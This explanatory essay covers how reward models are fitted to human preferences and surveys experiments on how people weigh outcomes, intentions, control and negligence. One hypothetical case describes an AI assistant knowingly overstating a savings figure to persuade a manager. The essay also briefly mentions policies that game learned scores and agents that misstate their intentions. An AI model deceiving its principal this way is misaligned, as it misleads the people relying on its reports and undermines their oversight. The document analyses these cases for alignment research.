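# Reward models and human judgements about how an outcome was produced

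## Reward models, outcomes, processes and intentions

A reward model is a learned function that takes in a record of what an AI system did and returns a number that estimates how highly people would rate it. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning, a way of training in which a system tries out actions and shifts towards those that earn more reward. In a computer game the score can serve as the reward, but most of the work people want done has no score. Nobody can write down a formula for a good summary or a considerate email, though most people can tell a better one from a worse one. Developers therefore collect human judgements, fit a reward model to them and train the system on the model's output. Researchers call the rule by which the trained system chooses its actions or words its policy.

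People often judge how a result came about as well as the result itself. They may judge two identical results differently if one came from skill and the other from luck, or if one came from an honest mistake and the other from a lie. Whether a reward model can represent these judgements depends on what the judges saw, what question they answered and what the model receives as input.

### From comparisons to a score

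Learning from human rankings is a fairly old idea. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues scaled it up to deep neural networks, which they trained to play Atari games and move simulated robots. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then watched pairs of video clips of the system in action, each clip one to two seconds long. They could pick one clip, call the two equally good, or say they could not compare them, in which case the researchers left the pair out. The average answer took three to five seconds.

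To turn these picks into scores, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking items by paired comparisons. It assigns each item a hidden score r and assumes that judges usually, though not always, pick the item with the higher one:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a judge picks A is 50%. A lead of one point raises it to 73%, and a lead of three points to 95%. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to estimate how likely one is to beat the other. As Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predictions.

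Fitting the model means adjusting r, in practice the weights of a neural network, until the predictions agree with the recorded picks as well as they can. The usual measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss:

L(r) = −Σ [ y · log P(A preferred to B) + (1 − y) · log P(B preferred to A) ]

The sum runs over all the pairs. The label y is 1 if the judge picked A, 0 if the judge picked B, and one half for a tie. When r scores A two points higher than B, the pair adds about 0.13 to the loss if the judge picked A and about 2.13 if the judge picked B. Confident mistakes therefore add a lot to the loss, and fitting adjusts the scores to remove them where possible.

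This loss does not include the judge's reasons. One judge may prefer a clip because the robot looked steadier and another because it got further, but their preferences look the same in the data.

Christiano and colleagues scored a clip by adding up the predicted rewards of its steps, and they allowed for a 10% chance that a judge had answered at random. They trained the policy on the predicted reward while collecting judgements on new clips of its behaviour and fitting the reward model to those judgements. The reward function's inputs were the observations and actions at each step in the robot tasks, and the four preceding observations in the Atari games. So even the first of the modern reward models used more information than final results.

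With language models, judges usually compare pieces of text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the procedure to OpenAI's GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, with a ranking of nine yielding 36 pairs. The reward model gave each prompt and response a single number, and its loss was the one above, averaged over the pairs from each prompt. The researchers then trained the language model to earn a high score from the reward model, minus a penalty for drifting from the model they started with. The penalty is there because a policy trained too hard to raise a learned score tends to produce outputs that score well without being any better.

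The contractors who supplied the training data agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of the labellers whose data they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and the choices of other labellers with 69.6% accuracy. A reward model of this kind predicts one labeller's choice about as well as a second labeller would.

The mathematics has hardly changed since. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) still presents the Bradley–Terry probability and the cross-entropy loss as the standard framework, applied to pairs of trajectories. A trajectory is the full, ordered record of the situations, actions and results in an episode. The share of training that rests on human preferences, however, has changed. In the September 2026 edition of his textbook, Lambert describes learning from preferences as one of three methods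 that developers apply to a language model after its initial training. The other two are imitation of good examples and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

### Why judges look at results

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explained why this approach might carry over to hard tasks. They separated learning what to achieve, which the user teaches through feedback, from learning how to achieve it, which they left to reinforcement learning. Their working assumption was that, for many tasks, people find it easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce or teach the right behaviour. For instance, writing an excellent research paper takes expertise and luck, but reviewers routinely assess papers they could not have written. Under this division, the user "only has to evaluate outcomes", and the learning algorithm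 works out which earlier actions led to good ones.

Leike and colleagues note an exception to the assumption that evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. If the outcome is only a yes or a no, evaluating it may be no easier than answering the question. They think the assumption holds if the user also wants an explanation, because an explanation is typically easier to evaluate than to produce.

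The assumption is about effort, and it seems plausible for many tasks. It doesn't establish that the user cares only about the outcome. If a manager cares how an assistant obtained her signature, then the method is part of what she wants, and she hasn't taught the system what she wants until her feedback covers it.

The term "outcome reward model", as Lambert explains it, means a model that predicts whether an answer is correct, which is narrower than a reward model fitted to comparisons of results. Its training data are single solutions, say to a school mathematics problem, each labelled 1 or 0 for the final answer, with no comparisons or preferences between solutions. The model estimates the probability of correctness at every token (a word or part of a word) of the solution. A solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning is still labelled 1.

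A reward model fitted to comparisons of results estimates which of two results people would prefer. For many such results, such as two holiday plans, "correct" has no clear meaning. Preference models and models that estimate correctness can start from similar data. Lambert counts a model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of right and wrong answers as an ordinary preference model. Process reward models are a third kind, which score each step of a solution.

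### One purchase, three reports

Suppose an AI assistant writes a report on a purchase that a company is considering, and includes an estimate of the savings. The report persuades the manager to approve the purchase, which turns out well.

In case A the report is accurate. In case B it overstates the saving because the assistant misread a spreadsheet. In case C the assistant knew the true figure but wrote the same report as in case B, word for word.

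The outcome is the end result of an episode, described without saying how it came about. In all three cases, the company has made the purchase and is better off. In B and C the manager also ends up with a false belief about the saving, which can be counted as a result too, but this only distinguishes A from the other two cases, because the belief is the same in B and C.

The process is the series of steps that led to the outcome, as far as the trajectory records them. In A the assistant opened the spreadsheet, took the right figure and wrote it down. In B it took a wrong figure. In C it took the right figure but wrote down a higher one. A detailed log might show the difference between B and C, for instance if the assistant used the true figure in a calculation before it wrote the false one. A log that records only "opened file" and "sent report" would be the same for both.

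Decision quality is how good a choice was given what could be known at the time, whatever happened next. The definition follows Baron and Hershey (1988), who argued in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* that information available only after a decision has no bearing on its quality. They also showed that people find it hard to judge this way. In their first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 to 3 and were told to rate the decision itself and the thinking behind it. One physician went ahead with a bypass operation that kills 8% of patients. The students gave the decision 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died, although they knew the odds, which were the same in both versions. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people and found the effect again, even among participants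 who had said that outcomes should not count.

In the purchase example, decision quality distinguishes A from B and C. In B and C the assistant gave the manager a wrong figure when the right one was in the spreadsheet, and the good outcome doesn't make that a better decision. The concept is less useful for distinguishing B from C. The figure in B was reasonable given what the assistant believed after its misreading, but not given what it could have found out by checking. The definition uses the second standard, so both reports count as bad decisions.

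B and C differ in intention, meaning what the agent was trying to bring about, given what it believed and which alternatives it had. In B the assistant tried to inform the manager and failed, while in C it tried to make her believe something it knew to be false. The choice set (the actions open to the agent) included an accurate report in both cases, but only the assistant in C knew it was passing one up. Baron and Hershey use the term "actor information" for facts like this, which only the decision-maker knew at the time. They accept that a judge who lacks this information may reasonably treat the outcome as a clue to it. The outcomes in the purchase example don't provide even that clue, because all three match.

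When Leike and colleagues or Ouyang and colleagues write about learning intentions, they mostly mean the user's intentions, whereas B and C differ in the assistant's intention. Ouyang and colleagues did encounter this second kind of intention when they tried to evaluate honesty. They wrote that measuring honesty would require comparing a model's output with its "belief" about the correct output, and that they had no way to infer beliefs from what they called a big black box. They instead measured truthfulness, meaning whether the model's statements about the world are true, and B and C get the same score on such a test.

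### Culmination outcomes and comprehensive outcomes

A version of this problem arises in the economic theory of choice. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) argued that a person's preferences may depend on the process of choosing, including who makes the choice. He distinguished culmination outcomes, which are only the final results, from comprehensive outcomes, which also include the act of choice. In one of his examples, a guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host put her in the most comfortable chair, but would not rush to take it herself. The culmination outcome is the same either way, since she ends up in that chair, but she much prefers the comprehensive outcome in which the host chooses it for her.

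Sen held that an appropriately formulated theory of maximising behaviour can still accommodate such a person, although some of the regularities that standard models of rational choice assume would have to change.

Purchases A, B and C have the same culmination outcome, so a reward model that receives only that outcome must give them the same score, whatever the judges think of lying. One that receives the comprehensive outcome can score them differently. Leike and colleagues use a function of the second kind in a short existence argument. Let H be the set of histories, or sequences of actions and observations, that count as aligned behaviour. The function rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far is in H. If H is not empty, any optimal policy for this reward produces behaviour from H with probability 1. Leike and colleagues add that a real reward model might lack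 the capacity to represent such a function, or might need more data to learn it than anyone could supply.

The argument shows that the formalism can represent process. It is less able to represent intention, because a history lists only what the agent did and observed. Two assistants who open the same file and send the same report could leave identical histories, even if one misread the figure and the other read it correctly. H would then contain both histories or neither, so B and C would receive the same reward.

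## Economic games in which the same payoff is judged differently

Sen's garden party is a thought experiment, but economists have run similar tests with real money. They keep the payoffs fixed, change how the payoffs came about and see whether people respond differently. Someone who cared only about culmination outcomes would respond the same way each time.

Many of these tests use the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who wanted only money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers of less than a quarter of the total. Rejecting an offer costs them money, so a rejection is presumably a more serious sign of disapproval than a low mark on a rating scale.

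### One offer and its alternatives

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, had the proposer choose between two offers. One was always 8 points for the proposer and 2 for the responder (8/2), while the other varied. When the other offer was 5/5, 44% of responders rejected 8/2, compared with 9% when it was 10/0.

In two other games, responders rejected 8/2 less often than when the alternative was 5/5 and more often than when it was 10/0. In one, the alternative was 2/8, so the proposer could be generous to the responder only by being unfair to himself. Both differences were significant in this game. In the other, both options were 8/2, so the proposer had no choice, and 18% of responders still rejected the offer.

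The 18% is hard to interpret, because these responders gave up money to punish someone who could not have done otherwise. They may dislike unequal results. But when Charness and Rabin (2002) let 36 people choose between taking 200 units while another person got 800 and leaving both with nothing, all 36 took the 200. Those participants knew they might end up in either role, which could have made them more tolerant of inequality. Some responders in the 2003 experiment may also not have realized that the proposer had no choice.

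In *Fairness overrides reputation*, Güney and Newell (2013) repeated the four games with 50 psychology students. They then ran a version with 45 participants that kept the same pairs of options but removed the proposer's control over which option the responder received.

| Alternative to 8/2 | Rejected 8/2 when the proposer chose | Rejected 8/2 when the proposer had no control |
|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 60% | 37% |
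| 2/8 | 42% | 33% |
| 8/2 (no alternative) | 14% | 22% |
| 10/0 | 18% | 15% |

The results mostly match the original pattern. With a proposer in control, the gap between the 5/5 game and the 10/0 game is 42 percentage points, similar to the 35 points in the 2003 experiment. Without a proposer in control, the gap is 22 points. About half of the effect therefore remains when nobody has chosen the offer, which suggests that intention doesn't explain all of it. An 8/2 split may just look worse next to 5/5, however it was picked.

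These numbers are rough. The samples are small. Güney and Newell also told participants that the offers came from other people in the session, but a computer made them, and some participants may have suspected this. The rates also vary between studies. Güney and Newell note that almost 28% of responders in an experiment by Sutter (2007) rejected 8/2 when the alternative was 10/0, about three times the original rate.

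Responders who expect to meet a partner again may also reject a bad offer to get a better one later, without blaming the partner for it. When Güney and Newell let players meet repeatedly and build a reputation, responders rejected on average 49% of the 8/2 offers that proposers were forced to make, compared with 14% in the one-off game.

### A person or a pair of dice

Blount (1995) removed the proposer's choice in a different way, by having a random device make some of the offers, and compared responses to these with responses to a person's offers. She found evidence that intentions matter when people respond to unfavourable offers. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008), in *Testing theories of fairness*, thought the comparison was sound but saw two problems with how she carried it out. Participants in the human condition made decisions as both proposer and responder before they learned their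 role, so they, unlike participants with the random device, had already imagined themselves as the proposer. In one condition, Blount also led participants to believe in human proposers who didn't exist, and some participants might have noticed the deception.

Falk and colleagues instead used the moonlighting game, which allows both kindness and harm. Players A and B start with 12 points each. A can take up to 6 points from B, or give B up to 6 points, which the experimenter triples. Taking 6 leaves A with 18 points and B with 6, while giving 6 leaves A with 6 and B with 30. B can then reward A, who gains one point for every point B spends, or punish A, who loses three.

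The participants were 112 students in Zurich, who played the game once, with each point worth one Swiss franc. In 33 pairs, A chose the move. In the other 23 pairs, the experimenter rolled two ten-sided dice in front of B to determine A's move. Every B stated a response to each of A's 13 possible moves before learning the actual one, which economists call the strategy method.

Falk and colleagues weighted the dice to match what people had done when other researchers ran the game earlier. For example, the dice had a 24% chance of making A give 6 points and a 7% chance of making A take 6. If the dice had usually made A take 6 points, B might have been angry about an unfair lottery, and this anger would have masked some of the effect of removing A's intention. The weighting also gave both groups the same expectations, because the Bs who faced a human A saw the same frequencies.

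This concern about unfair lotteries has some support. Falk and colleagues cite Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels (2005), who varied the odds in a random procedure and found that this affected how fair people considered it. People can therefore object to a process even when they have no one's intentions to blame.

| | A chose the move | Dice chose the move |
|---|---|---|
| Average sanction after A took 6 | 8.09 points | 1.43 points |
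| Average reward after A gave 6 | 6.55 points | 1.39 points |
| Median sanction and median reward for these moves | 9 and 9 points | 0 and 0 points |
| Bs who never rewarded or punished | 0% | 30% |
| Bs who rewarded giving or punished taking | 76% | 39% |

The figures for sanctions are the amounts A lost, and B paid a third of that. On average, B responded about a fifth as strongly when dice chose A's move as when A chose it, for both the worst and the best move. A responder who wanted only to narrow the gap between 18 points and 6 would have punished A equally in both conditions.

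Some people still responded when dice chose A's move, which suggests that they care about the result itself. With the dice, A's payoff from B's response rose by about 0.3 points for every point on the scale from taking to giving, compared with 1.2 points when A had chosen. The 0.3 is only weakly significant, and the median response to the dice was zero for every move, so the average comes from a minority of responders. A referee suggested that people might get upset about bad luck only when they experience it. If so, asking for responses in advance would underestimate the reaction to the dice and exaggerate the role of intention.

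Falk and colleagues also discuss incompetence, though they didn't test it. They expect people to punish a bad result if the agent could have done better but didn't try, and to punish less if the agent couldn't have. In the purchase example, the judgement of case B would then depend on why the assistant misread the spreadsheet.

Students may not be representative of other people. Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2007), in *Preferences, Intentions, and Expectations*, ran an ultimatum game over 10 euros with a representative sample of Dutch adults, in which 324 responders faced a human proposer and 255 received a randomly drawn offer. Only 5.2% were willing to accept every possible offer from a person, including nothing, compared with 19.1% when the offer was random. Intentions therefore affect responders in the wider population too, but in the researchers' statistical model, concern about the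 distribution of money outweighed intentions on average. Intentions mattered more to young and educated people, the groups that usually take part in laboratory experiments.

Their random draw made every offer equally likely, so it did not match how people make offers. If responders resented those odds, the comparison would understate the effect of intentions. Bellemare and colleagues also found that people were more likely to reject a low offer if they had expected such offers to be rare. Two judges with the same values might therefore disagree about an action because they have different ideas of what is normal.

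### Good intentions and bad luck

Replacing a person with dice removes both the person's intention and their control over the result. But people often have some control over results they didn't intend. Cushman, Dreber and colleagues (2009), in *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a “Trembling Hand” Game*, separated intention from control by having one player divide $10 with a die of her choice.

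One player chose one of three dice to roll. The "selfish" die gave her all the money on four of its six faces, an even split on one, and everything to the other player on the last. The "fair" die was weighted in the same way towards an even split, and the "generous" die towards giving everything to the other player. Her choice indicated which result she wanted, but every die could produce all three. The other player could then raise or lower her payoff by up to $9, at no cost to himself. The experimenters carried out his decision in only one game out of ten, so that a player who picked the fair die would look fair and not merely afraid of punishment.

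The responders in 30 pairs stated in advance how they would respond to each of the nine combinations of die and result. On average, they gave $1.47 less if the player had picked the selfish die rather than the fair one, and $4.29 less if the result was selfish rather than fair. Responders therefore gave less to a player who picked the fair die but happened to get everything than to one who picked the selfish die but got an even split.

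Some of the $4.29 may reflect a dislike of unequal payoffs. To estimate how much, Cushman and colleagues ran a second condition in which the player had to roll a die with equal chances of all three results. Responders gave $2.17 less after a selfish result than after a fair one. The remaining $2.12 appeared only when the player had some control, so the researchers call it the control effect. These two amounts and the intention effect of $1.47 add up to $5.76, close to the $5.77 difference in a third condition where the player decided the split directly.

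The dice experiments do not isolate the effect of intention. When Falk and colleagues replaced a human A with dice, the average sanction dropped from 8.09 points to 1.43. This shows that agency matters a great deal, but the drop could include a control effect as well as an intention effect.

Cushman and colleagues suggest that people may have learned to hold others responsible for accidents because doing so teaches those others to be more careful, which only makes sense if they have some control over what happens. Blaming people for results also protects against those who lie about their intentions. Neither reason applied in this anonymous, one-off game, but people may follow habits from situations where those reasons do apply.

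### Experiments that disagree

In other experiments that mixed choice with chance, participants gave more weight to intention. Charness and Levine (2007) studied wages set partly by an employer and partly by luck, so that the same wage could follow from different choices. They concluded that intention seemed to matter more than the distribution of money. In *Beyond Outcomes*, Schächtele, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2011) investigated why this conflicted with the trembling-hand result. They kept the three levels of intention and result but replaced the dice with wheels of fortune, made responders pay one token for every three they added or subtracted, and let them respond after seeing what had happened.

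A selfish choice of wheel lowered the response by 3.96 tokens relative to a fair choice, while a selfish result lowered it by 1.17 tokens, which was not statistically significant. Intention therefore had more than three times the effect of the result, whereas in the trembling-hand game it had about a third of the result's effect. However, this experiment had only eight responders, each playing 16 rounds, so its comparison of intention and result deserves much less confidence than the design might suggest.

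Schächtele and colleagues suspect that the strategy method explains the difference, because working through nine hypothetical cases on a sheet may not provoke the same reaction as seeing someone choose the selfish wheel. Brandts and Charness (2003) found a similar difference in how players punished lying. When a player had lied about intending to make a fair choice, others punished him in 9 of 16 cases (56%) if they were responding to the actual event, but in only 19 of 69 (28%) if they had decided in advance.

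The cost and form of the response could also matter. In an ultimatum game by Xiao and Houser (2005), people rejected 60% of offers worth a fifth of the total or less. When they could also send the proposer a message, they rejected 32%, and most of those who received low offers wrote something negative. They seem to have expressed their disapproval in the messages instead, so the rejection rate alone would have understated it. Labellers for a reward model don't normally give up any money by marking a response down, so their position is closer to sending a message than to rejecting an offer.

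Several studies found that intention had little or no effect, mostly on how people repay kindness. Falk and colleagues list Charness (2004), Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels (1998), Offerman (2002) and Cox (2004). They suggest that in three of these studies the difference in intention may have been too faint to notice, because the first player could be more or less kind but could not do harm. In some, repaying kindness also increased the total amount of money, which people may have wanted to do anyway. These explanations are plausible, but Falk and colleagues proposed them after the results were known. According to Schächtele and colleagues, Stanca (2010) later found no effect of intentions in a gift-exchange game.

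Strassmair (2009), in *Can intentions spoil the kindness of a gift?*, tested whether a giver's possible motives affect how people respond to a gift. Player A could send money to player B, who received three times the amount and then had either an 80% or a 50% chance of being able to return some, depending on the group. A gift looks more selfish when repayment is more likely, so B might return less in the 80% group. Among 100 participants, the amounts returned did not differ between the groups, but for some gifts, people in the 80% group reported more anger and contempt and less appreciation.

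The evidence that intentions affect how people respond to a payoff is stronger for bad intentions than for good ones. Falk and colleagues found that intentions had large effects on both rewards and sanctions, but neither Cushman and colleagues nor Schächtele and colleagues found a significant extra reward for a generous choice over a fair one in their main tests.

People might also weigh intention differently depending on what they are deciding. *To Punish or to Leave* adapts the trembling-hand game so that some responders decide whether to punish a player and others decide whether to play with that person again. It hypothesizes that punishment depends on both intention and result, while partner choice depends on intention alone, since an intention presumably predicts future behaviour better than an accident does. If this is right, the questions "how good was this action?" and "would you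 use this assistant again?" could produce different labels for the same case.

### When the agent reports its own intention

In most of these games the responder can see what the other player chose. In Schächtele and colleagues' second experiment, the responder had to rely on the other player's word. That player picked a wheel in private, saw the result and then said which wheel she had picked.

Players told the truth in 34 of 128 rounds and claimed a kinder choice than they had made in 90. They picked the selfish wheel 104 times out of 128 when their choice was hidden, compared with 53 times when it was visible. Responders disbelieved the stated choice 62.5% of the time but were still too trusting. They guessed the real wheel in 57.8% of rounds and would have been right in 81.3% if they had always assumed the selfish one.

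Claiming a generous choice lowered the response by about 2 tokens compared with claiming to have picked the fair wheel, roughly as much as admitting to the selfish wheel did. The sample is again tiny, but the result is a reason to be careful about using an agent's own account of its intentions as the record judges see. Judges may discount the account, and an agent with something to gain may misstate it.

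### The size of the effect as a difference in reward

The Bradley–Terry model gives a way to express these results on the scale of a reward model. Treat a responder who accepts 8/2 as preferring it to the 0/0 that follows a rejection. The acceptance rate then gives the difference between the two scores:

r(8/2) − r(0/0) = log [ P(accept) / (1 − P(accept)) ]

In the 2003 experiment, 56% of responders accepted an 8/2 split when the alternative was 5/5, and 91% accepted it when the alternative was 10/0. These rates correspond to differences of 0.24 and 2.31 points between the scores for accepting and rejecting, so the score for the same split has to rise by about 2.1 points when the alternative changes from 5/5 to 10/0. Güney and Newell's figures give a rise of 1.9 points with a proposer in control and 1.2 without one, which leaves around 0.7 points for the proposer's part in the choice. A 0.7-point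 lead alone would turn an even preference into one of about two to one.

A reward model trained on the payoffs alone, with equal numbers of responses from the 5/5 and 10/0 games, would predict a rejection rate of about 26% in both, although the real rates were 44% and 9%. To predict these rates more accurately, it needs the choice set as an input. To reproduce the results of the other experiments, it would also need information about what the agent tried to do and how much control the agent had over the result.

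The two-point figure shouldn't serve as a target for other settings. It comes from students judging offers made to themselves, whereas labellers often judge behaviour that affects someone else. Using it as a target would also treat differences between people as uncertainty in a single judge. In the trembling-hand game, 11 of the 30 responders based their response on the result alone, 14 based it on both the result and the intention, and the other five added $9 whatever happened. None responded to intention alone, so a reward model that ignored results would misrepresent these people too.

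## How people weigh intention and result in moral judgement

The players in these economic games judged how someone had treated them, but labellers are usually bystanders who judge actions that mostly affect other people. Psychologists study bystanders' judgements with vignettes, short stories written in several versions. If two versions differ in one detail and people rate them differently, that detail is the likely reason. Vignettes can also separate wanting a result from expecting it. A player who picked the selfish die presumably wanted all the money and expected to get it, but a story can include someone who expects a result she doesn't want.

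### Different questions, different weights

Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, separately varied what an agent believed, what she wanted and what happened. In one of his stories, Jenny has to weld pieces of metal with a partner in a sculpture class. Across versions of the story, she either wants to burn her partner's hand or only wants to join the metal, and she thinks either that the heat will travel down the metal and burn the partner or that nobody will get hurt. The metal then burns the partner's hand, or the partner happens to let go in time.

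Philosophers often call a result intentional if the agent both wanted and foresaw it. Cushman varied desire and foresight separately because a person can have one without the other. Someone who serves a guest a cake she believes is poisonous does something wrong even if she doesn't want to hurt the guest. She arguably does nothing wrong if she hopes the cake is poisonous but doesn't believe at all that it is.

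Cushman wrote eight stories of this kind, each with eight versions that covered every combination of three factors with two options each. Each participant read one version of every story. Separate groups of 160 people used a seven-point scale to rate how wrong the behaviour was, how permissible it was, how much blame the agent deserved, or how much punishment the agent deserved. The table shows how much of the variation in average ratings each factor explained.

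| Question | Belief | Desire | Harm | Effect of harm relative to belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong? | 62% | 21% | 3% | 0.22 |
| How permissible? | 63% | 21% | 3% | 0.22 |
| How much blame? | 50% | 13% | 22% | 0.66 |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% | 0.73 |

The last column is a conversion of the others. In a balanced design like this one, a factor's share grows with the square of its effect on the ratings, so the shares exaggerate the gap between strong and weak factors. Taking the square root corrects for this:

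effect of harm / effect of belief = √(share of harm / share of belief)

A burned hand raised punishment ratings almost three quarters as much as a belief that the hand would burn, but it raised wrongness ratings only about a fifth as much. Belief and desire together still explained 68% of the variation in punishment. These figures depend on the stories used, and harm would presumably count for more if somebody had died.

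The effects of the three factors were mostly additive, with very small interactions, so the shares can be used to roughly compare any two versions. For example, in one version Jenny expects the weld to burn her partner but doesn't want it to, and her partner lets go in time. In another, she wants to burn her partner but doesn't expect this weld to do it, and it does. If the effect of belief counts as 1, the first version scores 1 on every question, while the second scores about 0.8 on wrongness and 1.6 on punishment.

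Labellers would then give opposite labels to the same pair depending on whether they were asked "Which of them behaved worse?" or "Which of them deserves the penalty?" If half the labellers answered each question, a Bradley–Terry model would score the pair as nearly tied, just as it would if labellers were indifferent. The choice of question matters less for purchases B and C, where the assistant misreads a figure in one and knowingly falsifies it in the other. Both reports lead to the same result, so labellers should favour the honest mistake whichever question they answer.

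Cushman attributes the difference between the questions to two mental processes. In one, people start from a harm and look for whoever caused it. In the other, they start from an action and consider what the agent believed and wanted. On this account, judgements of wrongness and permissibility depend only on the second process, while judgements of blame and punishment depend on both.

He tested an odd prediction of the account. Suppose someone tries to cause harm and fails, but the victim suffers the same harm for an unrelated reason. If people start from the harm and trace it to another cause, they may stop there and not blame the person who tried to cause it. In a new version of the welding story, the partner lets go of Jenny's metal but then picks up a different piece of hot metal. Participants assigned less blame and punishment to an agent who failed when the victim was hurt anyway than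 when the victim escaped unhurt. Whether the agent had caused the harm now explained 56% of the variation in blame.

A further experiment used a story in which a runner sprinkles poppy seeds on a rival's salad, falsely believing that the rival is fatally allergic to them. In one version nothing happens. In the other, the rival dies because the salad already contained hazelnuts. More participants assigned no prison time when the rival died (34.5%) than when he lived (19.5%), with 200 people per version. In a second sample, with 100 people per version, the figures were 45% and 16%. Among participants who assigned any prison time, the length of the sentence did not differ significantly between the two versions.

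The effect appeared in two samples, but participants in both read the same pair of stories. The published text also mistakenly gives the hazelnut allergy to the poisoner instead of the rival, which may have confused some participants if they saw that version. Still, the result suggests that when judges review a long record of an AI system's behaviour, an unrelated accident later in an episode could make them more lenient about an earlier attempt to do harm.

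### Seeing one case or both

No participant in Cushman's experiments read both the lucky and unlucky versions of the same story. In *No luck for moral luck* (2019), Kneer and Machery asked whether people would still judge the lucky and unlucky agents differently if they could compare them.

In the first story, Anna is about to give her two-year-old son a bath when the phone rings in the next room. She tells him to stand near the tub, believes he will, and leaves for five minutes. When she comes back, he has drowned. Beth does the same, but her son is still standing where she left him when she returns. In one study, 196 people read about either Anna or Beth. In another, 95 people read about both and rated each.

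The table gives the size of the outcome's effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

| Judgement | Effect when people read one story | Effect when people read both | Rated Anna and Beth the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| Blameworthiness | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
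| Permissibility | 0.26 (not significant) | 0.06 (not significant) | 96% |
| Punishment | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

Most people who could compare the two women thought they had acted equally wrongly and were equally blameworthy, but more than a third of participants gave them different ratings for punishment.

A second story produced much the same pattern. A toymaker buys paint from a supplier with a history of lead problems and doesn't test it. In one version three children die, and in the other the paint is fine. Among 320 people who read both versions, 89% gave them the same rating for wrongness, 83% for blame and 90% for permissibility, but only 55% for punishment. According to the paper's summary, outcome affects all four judgements when people see a single case. But the difference for permissibility was not statistically significant in either of the studies that tested all four. Kneer and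 Machery suspect that a small effect exists.

Reading both stories makes the purpose of the study fairly obvious, so some participants may have given equal ratings to look consistent. But another 121 people, who had read no stories, answered a general question about two people who do the same thing in the same frame of mind and differ only in luck. About three quarters agreed that the two are equally wrong and equally blameworthy, while only a little over half thought they deserve equal punishment. Many people seem to hold the principle that luck doesn't affect wrongness or blame, and to apply it when they notice it is relevant.

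To find out why single cases produce a difference, Kneer and Machery asked 566 people about either Anna or Beth. On average, participants put the probability of an accident at 59% after reading about Anna and 47% after reading about Beth. They also agreed more strongly that Anna should have realised the risk was high, which is roughly what lawyers mean by negligence. They didn't think Anna had known or believed more about the danger than Beth had. In the toymaker study, perceived probability and negligence accounted for the effect of outcome on wrongness and blame, leaving no significant direct effect. Outcome still had a direct effect on punishment.

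These people may not have made a mistake, because an accident is some evidence that the risk was high. Someone who initially considered every probability from 0% to 100% equally likely could reasonably estimate the risk at 67% after an accident and 33% after none. The gap between the two groups was only 12 points. Kneer and Machery nevertheless favour the explanation that hindsight distorts people's estimates. They argue that negligence depends on the risk at the time of the action, which was the same for Anna and Beth. People who read both stories can see this, and they mostly rate the women equally.

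Judgements of blame resemble judgements of punishment in Cushman's data, but resemble judgements of wrongness in Kneer and Machery's. This may be partly because Cushman asked how much "blame" an agent deserved, while Kneer and Machery asked how "blameworthy" she was. Cushman pointed this out to them, and they mention unpublished findings by other researchers that "blame" produces more outcome-sensitive answers. If so, rewording a labelling instruction slightly could change how much luck affects the labels.

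### Negligence as a hidden variable

Some outcome effects are much larger than these. *They Should Have Known Better* (Nobes and Martin, 2021) begins with an experiment by Martin and Cushman in which a driver, Cynthia, steers through a big pile of leaves because her younger brother asks her to. When two children were hiding in the pile and the car killed them, 94% of participants wanted to punish Cynthia, with an average sentence of one to three years in prison. When the pile contained only large sticks, 85% wanted no punishment.

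The story does not mention how carefully Cynthia was driving. Nobes and Martin suspected that people assume she was more careless when the result is worse. They gave 343 people the same story with one of two endings. Some participants read nothing about Cynthia's care, as in the original, while others read that she had been careful, negligent or reckless.

Blame depended mainly on Cynthia's carelessness. On a scale from 0 to 10, the children's deaths raised blame by less than one point, mostly by making her look more negligent, and the statistical analysis found no sign of a direct effect. Punishment rose by 5.35 points, of which 4.54 were a direct effect of the deaths.

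When Cynthia had been negligent or reckless and the children died, 80% of participants wanted to send her to jail for at least a few weeks. Only 5% wanted this when she had been equally careless but hit only sticks, and 34% did when she had been careful but the children died. Most people wanted to jail her only if she had been careless and the children had died. A record that left out either whether she was careless or whether anyone died would make their judgements look much less consistent than they are.

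In *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*, Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023) use this explanation to reinterpret Cushman's welding story. When Jenny means no harm but burns her partner, people might think she should have asked the teacher whether the metal was safe to hold, or told her partner to wear gloves. The story mentions no precautions, and the burn suggests she took none. Some of the effect that Cushman attributes to the harm itself could therefore come from judgements about how careful Jenny was.

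Alicke, a psychologist who has studied outcome effects since the 1980s, has a rival explanation of the link between results and perceived negligence. In this account, people first react to a bad result and then look for reasons to condemn whoever caused it. Ratings of negligence would then be a justification for blame rather than its source. Correlating measures of negligence and blame can't show which comes first. Martin and Cushman (2016) decided against this kind of analysis in *Why we forgive what can't be controlled* because moral judgements also affect how people see an agent's intentions and causal role.

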